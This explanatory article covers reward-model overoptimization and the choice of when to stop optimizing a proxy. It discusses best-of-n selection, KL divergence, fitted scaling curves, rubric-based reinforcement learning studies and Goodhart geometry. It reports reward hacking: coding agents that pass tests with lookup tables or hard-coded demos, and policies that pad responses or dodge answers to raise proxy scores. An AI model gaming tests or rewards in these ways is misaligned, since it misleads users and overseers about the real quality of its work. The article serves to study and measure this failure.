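# Detecting when optimizing a proxy starts to hurt, and stopping in time, in bounded tasks

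## What is overoptimization of a proxy, and what counts as its onset?

Overoptimization is the stage of optimization where raising a measurable score further makes the real result worse. It can happen whenever an AI system optimizes a score that only approximates what its users want, and it often follows a stage in which raising the score improved the result.

A customer asks a coding service for a program and supplies twenty tests. The service has a language model write n candidate programs, runs the tests on each, and returns the candidate that passes the most, choosing at random among ties. This method is called *best-of-n*. The customer wants a program that works, so whether the program works is the *true objective*. The number of tests passed is the *proxy*, the measurable score that the service tries to increase, and it only approximates the true objective. *Optimization pressure* is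 how hard the service pushes the proxy, which here means how many candidates it compares. A *policy* is the rule or model that turns a request into an output. The language model alone is the starting policy, and the model plus the selection step is an optimized policy.

Here is an example of the rise and fall, with invented numbers. Suppose that 60 in 100 candidates are poor, pass ten of the twenty tests and never work. Another 39 are honest attempts, which pass every test except a faulty one that expects a wrong answer, and 80% of them work. The last one is just a lookup table of the twenty expected outputs, so it passes every test but never works. If the service draws n candidates, it returns an honest attempt whenever they include at least one honest attempt and no lookup table. The customer's chance of getting a working program is therefore 0.8 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ).

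| Candidates compared (n) | Average tests passed by the returned program | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 18.9 | 72% |
| 100 | 19.6 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | under 0.01% |

The chance peaks at n = 8. That is the *turning point*, the pressure at which true performance is highest. Any further pressure lowers true performance and counts as overoptimization. By n = 100, the customer would do better with a single unselected draw, even though the average number of tests passed is still rising.

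The term "overoptimization" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which applied it to *reward models*, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score outputs. Because human judgments are expensive, the experiments used a second, larger model, the *gold reward model*, in place of the true objective.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control.

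Real tests are imperfect in less contrived ways. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop software in stages, stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. A gap of that size makes overoptimization possible but doesn't show that it happened.

### Counting optimization pressure

The number of candidates is a convenient measure of optimization for best-of-n but useless for most other methods. When a developer trains the model against the proxy, usually by reinforcement learning (adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely), the obvious measure is the number of training steps. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which training reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy while separate evaluations peak and then decline. But steps have no standard size, and a number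 of steps can't be converted into an equivalent number of candidates.

KL divergence, which applies to both methods, measures how far the optimized policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy's. If the starting policy produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the optimized policy produces it with probability π(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs drawn from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an example in which outputs are drawn from the starting policy until one lands in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in that set. If that probability is one in eight, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.08 nats.

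Best-of-8 moves the policy less than that, because the winner of eight draws need not come from the top eighth. When no two outputs tie, the formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u has density 1. The winner is the highest-scoring of n draws, so its u is below a level t only when all n draws have u below t. This has probability tⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u under the winner's density. Since log u averages −1/n under that density, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

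The formula gives 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats at n = 8 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000, so 125 times as many candidates produce about five times the divergence. Reaching 10 nats requires about 60,000 candidates.

This formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers have treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The optimized policy can at most return the better one every time, so its divergence from the starting policy never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. This matters for code, where many programs tie on the visible tests. In the example above, the real divergence is 0.86 nats at n = 8 and 4.60 at n = 1,000. It can never exceed log 100 (4.61 nats),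 the divergence of a policy that returns only lookup tables.

KL divergence is also hard to compare across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does, both before and after the true objective peaks, and they advise against using it for such comparisons. A policy can drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the true objective, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. OpenAI reported in 2022 that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, but that figure is specific to those settings and that method.

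### What counts as the onset

Two definitions are in use, and they can disagree. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, takes as the signal any step at which proxy performance rises while independently assessed performance falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look at the whole curve. Their "hacking threshold" is a level of pressure such that every higher level gives a lower true reward, even though the proxy and the KL divergence go on rising. (They write that the threshold is the largest such level. Since every point on a falling slope meets the condition, it has to be the smallest, and the peak is in fact what their method solves for.)

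The two definitions agree on a curve with a single peak but differ on one that dips first and recovers later. There, the one-step signal would fire at the start of the dip, and stopping then would miss the later gain. The whole-curve definition is safer, and it is what "turning point" means. Khalaf and colleagues list this shape along with three others: a steady rise, which has no turning point; a rise followed by a fall; and a fall from the first step, where the best policy is the starting one.

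A measured peak can also be an accident of sampling. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, count a downturn only if the drop from the peak to the end of the tested range is statistically distinguishable from zero. They found apparent peaks even in simulations where the theory rules out any fall. They also warn that a curve that rises all the way to the largest n tested could still fall at a larger n.

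**Plateaus.** Suppose all twenty tests are correct but incomplete, so some wrong programs pass every one. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding a program that passes, but the success rate levels off at the share of passing programs that work. On this plateau, extra candidates waste money but do no other harm. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, with the original unit tests as the proxy and a larger hidden suite as the true objective. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that selection by majority voting or reward models also levels off, well below the share of problems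 with at least one correct sample.

Whether a curve has a plateau or a turning point can depend on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per task and stopped at the first one that passed the visible tests. They scored a working program as 1, no program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a penalty of between 0 and 8. Varying the penalty changed the true objective but not the programs or the visible tests. With no penalty, the score rose with more attempts and then flattened. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. This is because easy tasks yield a passing program within a few tries, which leaves mostly hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

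A growing gap between proxy score and true value is weak evidence that true value has started to fall. Some gap is expected because of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bid in an auction to overestimate what the item is worth. Best-of-n has the same bias, since the candidate with the highest proxy score is likely to be one whose score is too high. This makes the proxy a poor forecast of quality, but quality need not fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true value X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. For each extra point of proxy score, the expected true value rises by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is half a point if the two variances are equal. The expected true value therefore keeps rising even as the gap widens indefinitely. Wahi gives a simpler example, a proxy that overstates every output by the same constant and so still ranks them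 all correctly.

**Stopping to save compute.** Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs of coding agents and scored the intermediate versions of each patch with hidden tests. In one widely used agent framework, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran some 18 further commands after its own tests first passed, at 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them it then submitted the patch it already had. Cutting that work short saves money and has nothing to do with overoptimization. To find out whether stopping also affects quality, they split the change in the success rate into three factors:

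ΔQ = −r · u · δ.

Here r is the share of runs in which the stopping rule fires, u is the share of those in which the patch would have changed afterwards, and δ is the net repair per change, meaning fixes minus breakages. Stopping lowers quality if δ is positive, because the agent was still improving its work, and raises it if δ is negative, because the later changes did more harm than good. For most of the models, later changes fixed more than they broke. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash they broke more, so stopping early improved the result, which is the pattern overoptimization would produce. Unlabelled runs are enough to measure r, u and the money saved, but measuring δ requires the hidden tests.

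### Bounded tasks and what a stopping rule may know

A *bounded task* has a fixed scope and a limit on time, steps, candidates or other resources. The coding request qualifies if the customer wants one program by a deadline and the service can generate at most fifty candidates. An open-ended instruction to keep improving a product does not qualify. Wahi's list of budgets includes samples, training resources, context length and permitted edits, and he separates these from limits on behaviour. In best-of-n, a cap on candidates also caps KL divergence, which cannot exceed log n. A cap on the length of prompt edits does not limit behaviour in the same way, because a one-line edit to a system's instructions can change its behaviour substantially and a long one may change very little. A resource limit can also stop optimization before the turning point. If a service can generate only five candidates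 and the turning point lies beyond five, overoptimization does not occur.

A *stopping rule* decides, from what the system's operator can observe, when to stop optimizing. Rules differ most in what they need to know.

Some stopping rules use only the proxy. The service could stop once the average score flattens, or once an agent's tests have passed twice on an unchanged patch. Suppose instead that the twentieth test is sound and covers a case that only some customers meet, and that the one program in 100 that passes it always works. The test scores stay the same, but the chance of a working program now rises from 32% at n = 1 to 80% at n = 8 and 93% at n = 100, so the service should draw as many candidates as its budget allows. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish this case from the original one.

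Other rules combine the proxy with an assumption about its error, such as a limit on how far the proxy can depart from the true objective or a claim about the shape of the error's distribution. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is independent of true quality and normally distributed, the expected true quality of the best-of-n pick never declines as n grows, but if large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, it eventually falls back to the level of a random draw. The operator has to get the assumption from somewhere other than the proxy scores.

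The remaining rules use the proxy together with some *true labels*, each a direct measurement of the true objective on one output, such as an expert's verdict or a hidden test result. Khalaf and colleagues calibrate their choice of n once, on a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Gui and colleagues use half of their labelled outcomes to choose a cap on n and the other half to check that the cap helps. The choice of which outputs to label matters. In the coding example, a random sample of fifty programs would include no lookup tables about 60% of the time.

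Labels also lose their value if the system can optimize against them. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents had access to the hidden test suite while they worked. They passed it with a throwaway demo that hard-coded the tested state, and left the library the user had requested unused or missing.

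## How has the rise and fall been measured?

To plot true performance against optimization pressure, researchers must measure the true objective at many levels of pressure, on enough prompts to detect small differences. Gao and colleagues did this with their gold reward model, and many later experiments use the same method.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues used the same setting as OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The prompts were ordinary written instructions, and in the main experiments the starting policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward model had 6 billion. The policy wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair was labelled as better. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3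 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way without using it in the optimization. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

For best-of-n, one batch of samples gives the whole curve. The researcher draws N candidates for a prompt, scores each with the proxy and gold models, and sorts them by proxy score. The candidate ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random group of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected gold score for every n up to N. A training run, however, needs new outputs and new gold scores at each checkpoint.

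### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the average gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ for each method and each proxy. Broadly, a determines the initial gain and b determines the later loss.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high divergence, but they had already seen the high-divergence data when they chose it. That formula can't be right very close to zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. The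 alternatives they tried with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·exp(a/b − 1).

(One of the paper's captions gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

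In an invented best-of-n case with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. By the best-of-n formula in the previous section, that corresponds to about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

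The top of this curve is very flat. Any n from about 480 to 4,500 gives a gold score within 0.01 of the maximum, so a researcher would need very precise measurements to locate the peak, but an operator who misses it by a factor of two loses almost nothing. The gold score also declines slowly, returning to 0 at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. The decline was much faster in the previous section's coding example, because one kind of worthless program had the highest possible proxy score.

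Small errors in the constants cause large errors in the estimated peak. In this example, overestimating a/b by 10% moves the estimated peak from 1,400 candidates to about 5,200. For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at the peak is exp(2a/b − 2), so when a/b is 3, the same 10% error makes the estimate 82% too high.

### What moves the curve

Larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both methods. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every proxy size, so the peak moved outward only because b fell. More comparison data also raised the gold scores, but a and b changed less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

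Policy size mattered less, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the only one of the two curves an operator can see in normal use.

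The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For one prompt in the experiment, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55. The proxy score never fell as n increased. The turning point for a single bounded task may therefore not lie where the average curve peaks.

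### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the related methods IPO and SLiC train the policy on preference data without first fitting a reward model. Compared with the starting policy, they raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The policy's probabilities act as an implicit reward model, and agreement with the recorded preferences replaces the proxy score.

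In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether performance still rises and falls. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of the constant that controls how far the policy may move. As a stand-in for the true objective, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset.

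For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the runs allowed the most KL divergence, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment therefore supports a rise and fall but doesn't determine which of these two formulas is correct, and they imply different rates of decline past the peak.

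The usual training statistics didn't reveal the turning point. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward model was clearly related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that many policies do equally well on the training loss when the set of preferences is finite. Their simplest example has three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two responses minimizes the loss, and so does a policy that always gives the third, which appears in no label.

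### Where measurement stands in 2026

Recent experiments include clear falls, plateaus and declines with no earlier rise.

The clearest falls come from training on *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a language-model judge checks one by one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, once on medical prompts and once on science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had two judges grade the same responses to a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, gave the gold score.

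On the medical benchmark, the gold and proxy scores first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell much further, dropping 21.5 points by step 600 from a peak of 67.5% near step 200.

They tested a remedy called rubric dropout, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric. In the science run, the fall from the peak shrank to 18.0 points with about 30% of criteria dropped and to 16.4 points with about 50% dropped. The peak still came near step 200, at 69.4% and 69.8% respectively. On the medical benchmark, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 28.2% without dropout, 29.2% with 30% dropout and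 30.1% with 50%. With 60%, it was lower than without dropout. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it, and in the science experiment, stopping the ordinary run near step 200 would have given a better policy than training with dropout to step 600.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that gold ratings fell after a peak when they trained policies to write stories. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories, either answering directly or reasoning in writing first. The gold evaluator was a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and they converted its pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct ones on a fixed set of story pairs, but the policies they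 trained lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish, compared with 60 for direct judges. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy can be optimized against it before quality falls.

Policy size also seemed to matter more here than in the 2022 experiments. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL divergence, while these peaks are located by training step.

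**Plateaus.** In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran each of four combinations of policy and proxy three times. They checked the policy every 10 steps for 600 steps, averaging the scores from two gold reward models. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off. In the first run, the gold score peaked at step 370, but the later drop was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the plateau to a penalty on KL divergence, which had acted much like early stopping in the 2022 experiments. An exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger drop, though only of 0.067 standard deviations.

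*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a plateau. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score rose sharply on medical and science prompts, while the score from a panel of reference judges improved much less and then levelled off. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a coding testbed that records the exact true reward, that reward levelled off for two models and dropped for two others when cheating began. The shape can therefore depend on the model, even with the same testbed and kind of proxy.

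Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that counted citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, while the proxy score rose. If accuracy improved at all, it did so before step 15. It is plausible that it never improved, since the proxy score had almost no correlation with correctness during training.

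Accuracy later fell to 0.072 on a larger set of 320 questions. The instructions put the answer on the last line, but the system cut every response off at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it, and the share with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 readable answers that remained, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model's legal reasoning got that much worse. A user under the same limit would still get few readable answers. Sahoo and Shenk have not yet tested whether a higher limit would restore the answers.

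### What a gold model can stand for

Researchers can use a gold model as a fixed standard and optimize a policy against a proxy that imperfectly copies it. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the policy has become worse by that standard.

The standard may itself differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and human intent. The riddle shows that the second gap can be large, since the gold model scored the sentence about potholes higher than "A sponge".

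An average gold score can also miss a serious loss. Wang and colleagues asked their policies a separate set of factual questions. When both policy and proxy came from the Llama family, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%, even though the policy's average gold score rose over training. The policy had learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Anyone who wanted correct answers would have had to stop much earlier than the gold curve indicated, or not train against that proxy at all.

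A gold model and a proxy are especially likely to share blind spots when they are closely related. If both overrate the same kind of response, optimization raises both scores, and the measured turning point comes too late or never appears. Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models and trained the proxies on the gold model's labels. When the gold score peaked in one of their runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. They also had a different judge compare the best policies trained with direct and reasoning judges. It preferred the direct-judge policy's stories in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the advantage seen in the gold ratings.

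A gold model may also err in the other direction, by underrating good responses of an unfamiliar kind. This bias can make the gold score fall when the responses haven't got worse, but only if it grows as the policy changes. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledged this and examined the responses. Late in training, the policy without dropout wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science benchmark all of its responses reached the length limit. This makes it more likely that the gold score fell because the responses got worse.

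### When to believe a peak

The winner's curse also applies to the highest point on a noisy curve. The *Rubric Dropout* runs have about 30 checks each. Suppose true performance were constant at 30%, each of the 1,000 medical prompts were a single pass-or-fail question, and errors were independent between checks. Each score would then have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the best of 30 would be about 3 points above the true value by chance. That is about as large as the difference between the medical peak of 31.2% and the later average of 28.2%.

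The real noise is probably smaller, because each prompt has about twelve criteria and every check uses the same prompts. The two smaller models' scores also fell on this benchmark, so the medical fall is likely real, but its size and the location of the peak are uncertain. The science fall is far too large for this kind of noise to explain.

A researcher can reduce the bias by choosing the peak using half of the prompts and measuring the later drop on the other half. Comparing the two checkpoints prompt by prompt also removes the noise from some prompts being harder than others. Wang and colleagues smoothed the curve before locating its peak, for the same reason.

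Small test sets make the rise and fall harder to measure. The legal study's three accuracies correspond to 42, 37 and 28 correct answers out of 84, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The first two are statistically indistinguishable, and the drop from the first to the third is a little over two standard errors if the questions are treated as separate samples. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses an exact true reward, but its checks during training used only 8 episodes. If each episode either succeeded or failed with even odds, the standard error would be 18 points for those checks and 5 points for the final scores, which used 96 episodes.

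The spacing of the checks also affects the apparent shape of the curve. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, using an imperfect predictor to choose among candidate actions. On one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, results worsened between 30 and 50 candidates and partly recovered at 75. If the tests had ended at 50, the curve would have looked like a simple rise and fall. The paper selected some of its examples because they showed stronger effects, so they are weak evidence of how common a fall is.

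Finally, error bars from a single training run don't include the variation between runs. *Rubric Dropout* has one run per setting, except for the 4-billion-parameter model on the medical benchmark, which Yang, Guo and colleagues trained twice with about 50% dropout. The late gold scores of those two runs were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout. Dropout would appear to add 3 points based on the first run alone, but nothing based on the second.

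## Why does true performance turn round when a policy is trained?

An untrained policy usually has faults that lower both the proxy and the true objective, so correcting them raises both. Once those faults are gone, the only remaining ways to raise the proxy may lower true performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. It represents each policy as a point inside a many-sided shape, and the downturn in true performance comes when training reaches one of the sides.

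### Policies as points

Their account applies to a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a task with repeated decisions. At every step the system is in one of a finite number of states and takes one of a finite number of actions. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A reward t steps from the start is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy's *return* is its average total discounted reward. The proxy and the true objective are two reward functions for the same process, and the true objective is called the true reward.

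The *occupancy measure* turns a policy into a point. For each state s and action a, it is the sum

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t)

over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This gives one number for each state-action pair, so the policy becomes a list of discounted frequencies. Its return under a reward function R is then

return = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a),

which is the dot product of two vectors. Return depends on the policy's action probabilities in a complicated way, but it is a linear function of the occupancy measure. Nothing is lost in the translation, because dividing η(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the probability that the policy takes a there, for every state that it visits.

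A vector is possible only if no entry is negative and the discounted frequency of each state equals its probability of being the starting state plus γ times the flow into it from all state-action pairs. These conditions are linear, so the possible vectors form a convex polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Each wall corresponds to the policies that never take a particular action in a particular state.

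A reward function also has one entry for each state-action pair, so it is a direction in the same space. Moving the policy's point in that direction raises the return fastest. Any part of the reward vector that points out of the flat space containing the polytope doesn't affect how policies rank, so Karwowski and colleagues remove it before measuring the angle between two rewards. The angle is 0° exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

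### What happens at a wall

In an invented example, a system responds to one type of question with a polished guess, a checked answer or no answer. Because it makes only one decision, the occupancy measure is the probabilities of the three responses, and the polytope is a triangle. The proxy scores the responses 1, 0.8 and 0, and their true values are 0.4, 1 and 0. The starting policy chooses each response a third of the time. Training follows *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest.

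| Stage | Polished guess | Checked answer | No answer | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| At the wall | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Until it reaches the wall, training replaces missing answers with guesses and checked answers, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. At the wall, no missing answers are left. Training can then raise the proxy only by replacing checked answers with guesses, and each percentage point replaced adds 0.002 to the proxy and takes 0.006 off the true reward.

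Two angles determine whether this happens at a given wall in two dimensions. Let f be the angle between the proxy and the wall's normal, which points straight out through the wall. Let t be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, with the true reward on the same side of the proxy as the normal. Both rewards are scaled to length 1. Before the wall, each unit of movement in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos t.

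The wall blocks movement along its normal, so the policy slides along the wall instead. The sliding direction makes an angle of 90° − f with the proxy and 90° − f + t with the true reward. For each unit of movement along the wall,

- the proxy changes by cos(90° − f) = sin f
- the true reward changes by cos(90° − f + t) = sin(f − t).

The true reward therefore falls exactly when t is greater than f, which means that the normal lies between the proxy and the true reward. When the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, t changes sign and the rate becomes sin(f + t). With f = 20°, the proxy rises by 1 per unit before the wall and by 0.34 along it. The true reward can do any of the following:

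| Position of the true reward | Change per unit before the wall | Change per unit along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 30° from the proxy, same side as the normal | +0.87 | −0.17 |
| 10° from the proxy, same side as the normal | +0.98 | +0.17 |
| 30° from the proxy, other side | +0.87 | +0.77 |

As in the coding example, proxy scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because the proxy's curve is identical in all three. Knowing that the angle is 30° would not be enough either, because the true reward falls in one of the 30° cases and rises steeply in the other. Where the true reward falls, it falls more slowly than it rose, so the policy would have to move about five times as far during the fall as it did during the rise to lose everything it had gained.

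In the three-response example, f is about 11° and t is about 47°, and the true reward lies on the same side as the normal, so the true value falls.

### Why more training brings more risk

A real polytope has many walls, and a policy trained by steepest ascent may reach one after another, changing direction each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases from one straight segment of its path to the next.

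The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the second segment raised the proxy faster than the first. A straight line from the start of the first segment to the end of the second would make the same total gain over a distance no longer than the two segments together, so it would also raise the proxy faster than the first segment. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have taken the line instead of the first segment.

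The proxy's gain per unit of movement is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the direction of movement, so as the gain shrinks, that angle grows from 0° towards 90°. A true reward at angle t from the proxy can be at most t degrees further from the direction of movement, so true performance can't fall until the two angles add up to more than 90°. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit drops below sin t, which is 0.5 if t is 30° and about 0.17 if t is 10°. Karwowski and colleagues build a stopping rule on this condition.

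True performance can fall after that point, but it does not have to. Depending on the direction of the true reward, performance may keep rising at every wall the policy meets. And if the same policy is best under both rewards, training ends at the highest possible true performance, even if performance fell along the way.

In two dimensions, true performance can't recover once it starts to fall, because the direction of movement keeps turning the same way. In three or more dimensions, it can fall along one wall and then rise along the next.

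The smallest example in the paper has two states, two actions and two proxies, one of which is halfway between the true reward and the other. Only the more distant proxy produced a rise and fall. Its best policy was at a different corner of the polytope, and training turned towards that corner at the wall. (One sentence in the paper calls the halfway proxy the more distant one, but the printed reward values show the reverse.)

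### How often the fall occurs

Karwowski and colleagues estimated the frequency of the fall in simulated processes small enough to solve by computer, with no gold reward model or human judge. They used four kinds of environment:

- square grids, from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14, with exits at two opposite corners
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where any move next to the edge risked a slip
- processes with random transitions and between 2 and 512 states
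- branching trees between 2 and 9 levels deep.

In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They optimized each proxy by two methods. One finds the policy that maximizes the proxy reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The other chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value under the proxy. In both methods a single constant controls how random the policy is, and lowering that constant increases the optimization pressure.

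They rescaled returns so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The drop is the peak true return minus the true return at the highest pressure. (An appendix gives the subtraction in reverse order, which would make every drop negative.) The drop was greater than zero in 19.3% of the 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and training method. In the rest, true return peaked at the highest pressure.

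The 19.3% figure depends heavily on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real training runs overoptimize. Some of the proxies were close to the true reward by construction. Even two independent draws had much in common, since exits usually had positive rewards and other squares negative ones. Real proxies also tend to have systematic rather than random errors.

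The figure also counts drops of any size, and most were small. In a follow-up experiment on random processes, the average drop, including runs with no drop, rose with the angle between the two rewards, but the fitted line reaches only 0.03 at 90°, on the scale from 0 to 1. The angle explained about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. True performance also tended to peak earlier with more distant proxies. The number of states made no detectable difference, but agents that discount the future heavily had smaller drops.

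### A small angle can still be dangerous

An average over random processes can hide extreme cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs one such case with three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward. The system can stay in either of the first two states or try to move on. Leaving the common state takes a long time, and the goal state always leads back to the common state. The paper measures a policy by its average reward per step, but the geometry is the same.

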